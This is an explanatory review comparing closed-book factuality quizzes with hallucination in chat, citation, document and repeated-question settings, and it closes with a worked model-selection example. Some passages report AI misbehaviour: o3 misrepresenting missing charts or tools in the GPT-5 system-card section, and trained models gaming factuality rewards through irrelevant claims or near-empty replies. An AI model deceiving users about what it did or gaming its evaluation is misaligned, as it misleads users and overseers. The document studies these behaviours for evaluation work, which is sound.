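Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned caution from short questions and applied it to long replies. Their results can't confirm this because the training included both formats, but they do show that training can improve both at once. A separate test gives a reason to doubt that such caution generalizes. The researchers trained a model on questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when there was no answer. When they tested it without the instruction, it recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

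*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also found improvements in both formats. The researchers compared four ways of training Qwen3-8B, which initially had a hallucination rate of 60.6% on short questions and 61.9% in long replies. The reductions, in percentage points, were:

| Training | Short questions | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating selected replies | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse replies | 3.4 | 8.5 |
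| Reward based on VeriScore | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| All-or-nothing reward for factual correctness | 33.0 | 24.4 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, so here choosing the method with the lowest hallucination rate on short questions would also have meant choosing the best one for long replies. Accuracy would have been less helpful, because the all-or-nothing reward slightly lowered the model's overall accuracy on PopQA, one of the short-question tests.

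Amatya and colleagues reached a much less encouraging result in October 2026. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factuality and tested every version in the same way. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO reward long replies according to how many of their claims the evidence supports. KnowRL and FAITH use short questions with known answers and give credit for declining when appropriate. The biography figures below come from VeriScore:

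| Version | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Biographies: precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
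| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

FactGRPO had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model, and its biographies were slightly less precise. FAITH had the highest precision only because it had learned to reply so briefly that most biographies contained no supported claim. KnowRL's short answers hardly changed, but its biographies became clearly less precise. FLAME gave fewer wrong short answers, but its biographies did not improve.

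Changes in the short-answer results were thus a poor predictor of changes in the biographies. Scores on two short tests could also move in opposite directions. FactGRPO's accuracy rose by about 2 points on SimpleQA but fell by 18 points on TruthfulQA.

None of the methods clearly improved performance on short questions, so these results do not show that such improvements fail to carry over to long answers. KnowRL and FAITH come closest to testing transfer, since their rewards are designed for short answers, but neither made the model more reliable on SimpleQA. The researchers also trained each version only once, and on a smaller scale than in the original studies. When they tried to reproduce FactGRPO's original results, for example, they used about a tenth of the published training steps.

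FactGRPO gives credit for any claim in a long reply that the evidence supports, even if the claim has nothing to do with the request. In every version that wrote full replies, about two-fifths of the biographies contained such irrelevant claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more general requests. A model can therefore raise its long-form score by adding true but irrelevant statements, which would not raise its score on short questions with one correct answer.

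Error detectors have a related problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors to spot made-up details from a model's internal activity. On long replies, detectors trained on short answers did noticeably worse than those trained on long replies. The gap was smaller when detectors trained on long replies were tested on short answers, so a developer who can label only one kind of text would do better to choose long replies, even though short answers are easier to label.

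## Checking the score against real chat use

In a closed-book test, a model gives one short answer to each question, and each question is separate from the last. In real chats, people ask follow-up questions, request sources, attach documents and sometimes ask about things that don't exist. The chatbot may also search the web or get the same question again on another day. The test includes none of this, so its score is useful for judging chat use only if models that score well also make fewer false statements in conversation.

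### Errors on ChatGPT prompts

The most direct check is to give models the kinds of prompts that users send and count the false claims in the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of its GPT-5 models, describes such a test. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, looked for major and minor factual errors in the replies. The system card also gives the same models' SimpleQA results without web access. The table sets those beside the error rates in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart for the chat test. All figures are percentages:

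| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | Chat: false claims | Chat: replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-main | 46 | 47 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 12.9 | 20.6 |

SimpleQA accuracy correctly ranks GPT-5-thinking best and GPT-4o worst for false claims in chat. But o3 scored only one point below GPT-5-thinking, although the share of its chat claims that were false was nearly three times as large. o3 also scored well above GPT-5-main, which made fewer false claims and had about half as many replies with a major error. Using the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA instead would not have corrected this, because it was almost the same for o3 and GPT-5-main.

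GPT-5-thinking's replies contained an average of 7.2 correct claims, compared with 7.7 for o3, so its low error rate did not come from saying much less.

Better searching probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5-thinking's advantage in the chat test, where the models had web access that they lacked on SimpleQA. In OpenAI's tests with browsing turned off, GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore prompts, which ask for long replies. The two models' SimpleQA results differ only slightly, so SimpleQA missed an improvement that did not depend on search.

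The differences between the four models are more certain than their exact error rates because the same grader judged all of them. When people independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than people did. Still, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 5–13%.

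Rates from different reports may not be comparable, even for the same model. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives figures from the later system card for GPT-5.2. On prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the first system card, GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 4.5%. Between the two cards, the share of GPT-5 Thinking's replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. These opposite changes suggest that OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading, so the drop from 4.5% to 0.8% does not measure progress.

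### Follow-up questions and requests for sources

Most ChatGPT prompts are probably easier than the questions a lawyer or researcher might ask. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer exchanges on specialist subjects. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court can admit testimony that a mechanic on trial for assault said, the night before the alleged crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

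A second language model generates the user's two follow-up questions, one after each of the model's first two replies. Each conversation therefore contains three questions and three replies. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, a judging program extracts individual claims with their citations. It checks first whether the cited source exists and the citation details are right, and then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

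Spotting an error like this can require reading the paper itself. SAFE, an earlier checker that searches Google, uses only the short extracts in the search results. The HalluHard judge opens web pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the citations, compared with 94.0% for SAFE. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

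To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the legal, research and medical sets and checked up to five claims per reply. They used all 200 programming questions, but scored them differently. The judge looked for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single invention made the whole reply a hallucination. Some of the results, in percent, were:

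| Model | Average | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
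| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

These rates include true statements with the wrong citation as well as false statements. A model without search has to recall both the fact and where it came from. About five in six of Claude Opus 4.5's cited claims on research questions (84%) failed at least one of the two checks, but some of those claims may have been true. Counting wrong citations partly explains why GPT-5.2-thinking had a rate of 38% on HalluHard, even with search, but about 0.8% on ChatGPT-like prompts. HalluHard's questions are also much harder.

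### Whether a quiz predicts HalluHard results

Fan and colleagues did not compare their results with closed-book scores, but several of the same models have taken SimpleQA. The next table combines the HalluHard averages without search with the results in OpenAI's first GPT-5 system card:

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | HalluHard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 64.8% |
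| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 31% | 85.1% |

Within this family, the models' order on HalluHard follows their accuracy rather than their share of wrong answers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA because they declined more than half of the questions, yet they did worse in conversation. Similarly, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate on HalluHard was about 15 points higher than GPT-5-thinking's.

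The likely reason is that models decline to answer less often in open-ended conversation. Fan and colleagues found that models declined a separate set of short questions far more often than they declined in the long conversations. A small model that says "I don't know" when a quiz asks for one name may still write several paragraphs with citations when a user asks for an explanation. Because it lacks the knowledge, it then makes errors that it avoided on the quiz by declining.

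Accuracy is much less useful for comparing leading models from different companies. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 only 37%. Yet Claude did slightly better on HalluHard, with a hallucination rate of 60.0% to Gemini's 61.9%. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was a better guide, because it was also similar for the two models, at 28% for Gemini and 30% for Claude.

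So accuracy worked for models of very different sizes from one company but failed for two strong models from different companies. We would expect this if accuracy mostly tracks general ability. However, the comparisons involve only a few models, and the tests differ in subject as well as format.

HalluHard also shows that models hallucinated more in later replies in the three subjects that require citations. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes because its input for each reply includes the whole conversation so far. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared in later ones.

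Most of the incorrect references were therefore not repeats, so copying may not account for the whole increase. Follow-up questions may also elicit details on which a model is less accurate, as requests for longer biographies did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Asking the same follow-up questions in a new conversation would help separate the two causes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later replies, apparently because the follow-ups narrowed the task from building something to fixing one function. A closed-book test can't predict either trend, because each question starts a new conversation.

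### What web search changes

A model with web access can look up the answers to most short quiz questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with search, which is close to the highest score possible given the faults in the answer key. Search also helped a lot on HalluHard, but the best configuration still had a hallucination rate of 30.2%.

Most of the remaining errors concern what the sources contain. Fan and colleagues give separate failure rates for the research questions:

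| Model | Citation wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references for both models. But with GPT-5.2-thinking, more than half of the cited claims still lacked support in the source. An unsupported claim with a real citation may be more dangerous than an invented reference, because a user who looks up the title will find a real paper and may trust the claim.

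Search also changed which model did better. GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search, but a higher one with it. Even a perfect measure of the models' memories could not have predicted this, because it depended on how they used search. Fan and colleagues observed that GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude's advantage may come partly from citing pages it could read, and the order might change again if the search tool could open PDFs.

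The benefit of search also varied by subject. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions was about the same with or without search. Its rate on programming questions fell by half with search, while Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Questions that have no answer

People sometimes ask about a book that was never written or forget to attach the picture they mention. The right reply is to say that the book doesn't exist or the picture is missing. TriviaQA and the open version of Natural Questions contain no such cases.

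In OpenAI's first GPT-5 system card, o3 and GPT-5-thinking have nearly equal SimpleQA accuracy (54% and 55%), but they behaved very differently when an input or tool was missing. When OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts, a grader judged o3's replies deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5-thinking. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tools that a task required, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI classes these replies as deception because they misrepresent what the model saw or did, but they mislead users in the same way as hallucinations.

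Part of the improvement was specific to the kinds of tasks used in training. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The difference was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of underspecified and unanswerable questions. GPT-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases in which a model should decline to answer, and o3 recognized 44%.

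In their short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, using the same wording whether the item was fictitious or real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline when the item was fictitious and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough traces of an obscure item for a model to guess from, but none of a fictitious one. If they are right, a hard closed-book test about real but obscure subjects covers the case where models are more likely to hallucinate, provided that it counts wrong answers separately from declined ones.

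False beliefs are a different problem from fictitious names, because a model's training data may repeat the same false claims many times. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, mentions a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. As with TruthfulQA, a quiz about well-documented facts is a weak test of how a model handles such claims.

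### Questions about supplied documents

When a user attaches a contract and asks about its terms, the chatbot's answer needs to be faithful to the document, and its knowledge from training matters much less. Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on this kind of task in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, using 172 billion tokens across repeated runs.

Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to turn them into documents. No model could have learned these facts in training. The method also gives every question a known answer, so a program can mark the replies without a model grader. Some questions asked for a fact in one document. Others were traps that asked about a person or thing that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document, so any specific answer to them is invented.

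Five of the models show how little the two abilities have to do with each other. The results are for documents totaling 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words:

| Model | Facts found correctly | Trap questions answered with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |

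The first four models were within three points of one another at finding facts, but Llama 4 Maverick invented answers about 15 times as often as GLM 4.5. The models would have scored nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions.

Closed-book scores would have done little to predict these invented answers. On the short questions in *HalluLens*, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 405B and far more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. With documents, however, the 70B model invented answers to trap questions about as often as the 8B model (41.7% and 40.0%), while the 405B model did so for 26.5%. The rate at which models declined to answer would not have helped either, because the 8B model had declined most of the *HalluLens* questions.

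The amount of text matters too. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B both invented answers to 7.0% of the trap questions. At 200,000 tokens, the rate was 71.6% for GLM 4.6 and 11.2% for Qwen3 Next. Even a test that uses documents may therefore fail to predict results for documents of another length.

The median model invented answers to around 25% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens, which Roig treats as the typical rate. This rate covers only questions about things the documents don't contain, not all document questions. Users presumably ask such questions less often than ones the documents can answer, so a company would need to know how often its staff ask them to apply the rate to its own use. The study also leaves out the closed models that many companies use.

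### Asking the same question again

A chatbot may answer correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. From one run of a quiz, nobody can tell how often this happens. Suppose that two invented models each have an accuracy of 90% on 100 questions, and a tester asks the same questions on ten days:

| Model | Right on the first day | Right on all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| A always answers the same 90 questions correctly | 90 | 90 |
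| B has a 90% chance of being right on each question each day | about 90 | about 35 |

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of being right n times in a row is pⁿ. For B, that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The accuracy score is an average over questions, so it is the same for both models.

Asking a question twice will often expose B's errors, because the answers differ, but A will repeat the same false answer. The usual accuracy score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error. A tester can tell them apart by repeating a closed-book test, as in the SimpleQA study, which asked each question 100 times.

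*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's benchmark, examines chatbots' answers to questions of public interest in Britain. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the report, they assessed the replies to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

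Many of the replies were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some changes from day to day may come from new search results or a product update rather than chance in the model's choice of words, though the effect is the same for the person asking.

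Full Fact found two other faults that would be hard to see in a closed-book score. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A quiz that listed the English rule as its only reference answer would mark such a reply correct, even though it could mislead a user in Scotland. The report shows that these faults occur in ordinary use, but it covers only 22 questions, so it does not give a general error rate.

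Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more truthful. Developers can make its answers more consistent by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. In Roig's experiments, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But in 48 of the 90, a higher temperature led to fewer inventions on the trap questions. That split is too even to favor a high temperature, but it shows that removing chance does not reliably prevent inventions.

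### When a model has to rely on memory

Search and supplied documents reduce the need for memory, but closed-book tests remain relevant because much use still involves no search. Fan and colleagues consider SimpleQA largely saturated for models that can browse. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT has browsing turned on by default, while many requests that reach its models through other companies' software do not use it. OpenAI therefore tried to reduce errors from memory as well as improve browsing.

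Even a model with search cannot look up everything. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may write hundreds of lines of code and recall most of the function names from memory. In the HalluHard programming questions, models made more errors in calling functions, such as inventing a function or an argument, than in installing or importing packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names are often repeated online, while the details of how the functions behave usually appear only in full source texts. Famous and obscure facts in a quiz show the same pattern. More capable models also did better on the programming questions without search. GPT-5-nano invented something in 71.0% of its replies, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5-thinking.

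Small differences in reliability matter more as a task gets longer. If an agent uses 200 facts from memory and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is about 13%. At 99.9%, it is about 82%. So a closed-book test of the facts such a task requires would still be useful, even for an agent that can search.

The agent must also decide which facts to look up. It has no reason to check a wrong function name unless it recognizes that it is uncertain. A closed-book test is therefore most useful for a system with search when it records wrong and declined answers separately. In HalluHard, however, the small models that declined so many quiz questions did not hold back in the same way when they had to write several paragraphs.

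## Validating a measure and reporting it

A company planning a chat assistant can test whether a quiz score predicts how often its own product will make false statements. Suppose a garden-supplies retailer is choosing among 12 models to answer customers' questions about plants. Running a quiz such as SimpleQA on all 12 takes little effort, but checking their replies to real customers could take weeks. If both methods rank the models in much the same order, the retailer can rely on the quiz when new models appear.

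### Comparing the quiz with real prompts

The retailer should first write down what it wants to conclude. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model testing, advises testers to state how they will interpret a score, which population it applies to, how they will run the test and what decision it will inform. Here the population is customers' questions, and the decision is which model to use. The retailer might measure the share of replies with a serious error, meaning a false claim that could lead a customer to do the wrong thing.

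It then draws a few hundred prompts at random from past enquiries and removes personal details. Staff who chose the prompts themselves might favor unusual ones. The sample should include follow-up questions, photographs and unanswerable questions about as often as customers send them. Every model should receive the same prompts, with the instructions and search settings that the finished product will use.

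Staff who know about plants check the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Two people should check some of the same replies to measure how often they disagree. An automatic checker can do some of the checking once staff have compared its verdicts with their own on replies from every model.

Finally, the retailer gives the same model versions the quiz and records correct, wrong and declined answers separately. It should decide in advance which quiz measure to compare with the chat results, because if it tries accuracy and three error rates and keeps whichever fits best, the fit will be partly luck. A stricter test is to predict how models released later will rank and then check their replies too. *Measuring what Matters* uses the term "predictive validity" for a measure's ability to forecast future performance.

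*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that agreement between two tests depends on which models researchers compare, how many they include, and whether they look at the whole ranking or only the top.

### How much 12 models can show

Suppose the rank correlation between quiz accuracy and chat factuality, the share of replies without a serious error, is 0.6. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r, statisticians first convert it to

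z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The standard error of z is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), where n is the number of models. With r = 0.6 and n = 12, z is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.34. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.02 to 1.37, which converts back to correlations of 0.02 to 0.88, so the quiz could be anywhere from almost useless to an excellent guide. With 50 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.38 to 0.76.

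The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer often have similar strengths. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole families rather than single models. The retailer's twelve models come from only four companies, so they probably provide less information than the formula implies. Adding prompts would make each model's score more precise but would not make up for the shortage of models.

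*EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles in one review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Two tests can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models alike. A shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject. If the retailer uses one grader for both the quiz and the chat replies, the grader's biases could make the two rankings more alike than they should be.

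### Allowing for general ability

To see how much the quiz predicts beyond general ability, the retailer can calculate a partial correlation:

r(quiz, chat | ability) = (r_qc − r_qa × r_ca) / √((1 − r_qa²)(1 − r_ca²))

Here r_qc is the correlation between quiz and chat factuality, and r_qa and r_ca are their respective correlations with general ability. If these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 and the denominator is about 0.43, so the partial correlation is only about 0.09.

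This means that the quiz adds little to the general ability score, which correlates more strongly with chat factuality. The quiz still predicts chat factuality, and its correlation of 0.6 would be useful if the retailer had only the quiz score.

The result is also very sensitive to small changes. If the correlation between quiz and chat were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.33 instead of 0.09. With 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.55 to 0.67, so the retailer could not conclude that the quiz adds nothing.

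The choice of ability score matters too. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge tests and reasoning tests ranked models too similarly to separate the two abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that a general factor extracted from many benchmarks is often a proxy for model size. The retailer should at least leave trivia tests out of its ability score, because otherwise the calculation would remove part of what the quiz measures. *Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation with ability does not by itself make a measure good; random numbers would also have a low correlation.

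### Errors in the yardstick

These calculations assume the chat results are correct, but automatic measures of hallucination are often unreliable. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and the University of Southern California, compared six types of measure on four datasets. It used 37 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five methods of choosing the models' words.

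In two of the datasets, people had already labeled replies as hallucinated or not. The table gives each measure's average agreement with those labels as a weighted F1 score, which reflects both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A perfect measure would score 1, and guessing about 0.5.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.74 |
| Combination of five measures | 0.73 |
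| Critic, a classifier trained on conversations | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source text | 0.66 |
| Questions generated from the reply and checked against the source | 0.57 |
| UniEval's consistency score | 0.54 |

The judge did best on average, although Critic beat it on two of the five subsets. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but their appendix lists it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The combined measure scored 0.87 on one subset and 0.45 on another, so a good score on one kind of text did not guarantee one elsewhere.

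The measures mostly correlated weakly with one another, and some moved in opposite directions. The UniEval score classed 2,949 of 2,950 replies in one subset as hallucinations, yet it was right 83% of the time because most of the replies were hallucinations. The measures also scored declined answers differently. Google's small Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them good scores from Critic and the language-model judge but poor scores for similarity to the expected text.

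Many of these measures are old, and the human labels cover only conversations and questions with supplied or known answers, so the results don't show how accurate a current checker with web search would be. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports related problems in five stronger checkers, which judge whether a document supports a claim. On one set of dialogue summaries, two checkers were equally accurate overall, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of summaries with an unsupported claim by 18.3 percentage points, and the other overestimated it by 21.2.

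The two leading checkers were also wrong on 20% and 26% of comparisons between systems, either showing a significant difference where human labels showed none or missing one that the labels showed. None of the checkers reversed a significant difference in these tests.

Graders have reversed the ranking of two models in other work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

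A checker can make a large difference between models look small even if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones. If 5% of one model's claims and 2% of another's are false, the checker will reject 8.25% of the first model's claims and 6.3% of the second's. The second model makes 60% fewer false claims, but its rejection rate is only about a quarter lower because most of the rejected claims are true.

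Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true share = (accepted share + c − 1)/(a + c − 1)

Here a is the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and c is the share of false claims that it catches. In the example, the corrected error rates are exactly 5% and 2%. In practice, testers must estimate a and c from hand-labeled claims, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labeled answers, and that is still far too wide to separate 5% from 2%.

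The correction can also make estimates less accurate if testers label only one model's claims and apply the result to others. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it widened Gemma's deficit from about 12 points to between 22 and 33. Godbole and Jia found that a similar correction increased errors on three of four datasets. They advise against using the most accurate system's claims for labeling, because it produces too few false ones to show how well the checker catches them. The retailer should therefore label claims from every model it compares. If errors are rare, checking a larger sample entirely by hand may be simpler.

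Random errors in the chat results weaken the observed correlation with the quiz. If only 60% of the variation in chat scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.62, even if the quiz is perfectly reliable. The retailer can check for this by splitting its prompts randomly into two halves and seeing whether both rank the models similarly. This can reveal errors caused by the chance selection of prompts, but not a bias that affects both halves.

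### What to report

A useful report gives the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, so that readers can calculate every error rate. It identifies the model version, the exact prompt and the grader, and states whether search was on. It also includes results at several stated penalties for wrong answers and a separate measure of long replies. Fiedler adds that a report should state whether testers corrected the grader's verdicts, the grader's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.

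Google DeepMind's FACTS suite is one attempt to report several kinds of factuality together. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions based on what many users ask.
- Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine.
- Grounding asks for long replies based only on a supplied document.
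- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images.

The overall score is the average of the four. These are the results, in percent, for five of the 15 models:

| Model | Overall | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
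| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 45.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher on answering from memory, and Claude scored 16 points higher on keeping to a document.

Across all 15 models, closed-book accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.28 with Grounding (95% interval about −0.28 to 0.70) and 0.23 with Search. This is weak evidence that a closed-book score predicts the Grounding or Search score, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

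Like any accuracy score, the overall score does not separate wrong answers from declined ones. On the closed-book Parametric part, GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and answered about 16% wrongly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about 22% wrongly. Cheng and colleagues publish the share of declined questions for the Parametric and Search parts, so readers can calculate the share of wrong answers for those two.

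They also guard against vague replies on the Grounding part. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a reply stating only that the company "faced challenges" counts as inaccurate even though the document supports it.

The graders for this part are a weak point. On 320 hand-labeled replies, the two graders were right 76% and 72% of the time. A grader that accepted every reply would have been right 79% of the time, because that share of the replies kept to the document, but it would have caught no errors. The suite's published intervals for Grounding, typically about two points either way, seem too narrow to account for grading errors of this size.

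### Choosing between two models

In this invented example, the retailer has narrowed its choice to two models. It ran the quiz without search or example questions and tested the customer prompts with search on. The quiz grader agreed with staff on 97% of 200 answers from Model A and 96% of 200 from Model B. Staff checked all the other replies by hand.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz: correct | 62% | 50% |
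| Quiz: wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Quiz: declined | 8% | 40% |
| Quiz score at stated penalties of 0, 1 and 3 | 63, 34, −10 | 54, 41, 26 |
| Plant-care guides: false claims per guide | 1.4 of 28 | 0.6 of 20 |
| 600 customer prompts: good reply | 86% | 78% |
| 600 customer prompts: serious error | 8% | 3% |
| 600 customer prompts: no useful answer | 6% | 19% |

If the retailer considered only quiz accuracy, it would always choose A. With the results from the customer prompts, it can also weigh the seriousness of errors. If a good reply earns one point and a serious error loses L points, A scores 86 − 8L per 100 prompts and B scores 78 − 3L. The two scores are equal when L is 1.6.

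If a correct answer earns one point, the penalty for a wrong answer about watering might be half a point. A then scores higher, 82 to 76.5. But a wrong answer about whether lilies are safe for cats could kill a customer's cat. If the penalty for that error is ten points, B scores higher, 48 to 6.

With 600 prompts, the retailer can be fairly confident which choice is better only if L is below about 0.5 or above about 4.5. Between those values, the difference in scores could be due to chance. The retailer might use A for general gardening advice and B for questions about poisonous plants, but it would first have to test each kind of question separately, because the error rates of 8% and 3% are averages over everything customers ask.
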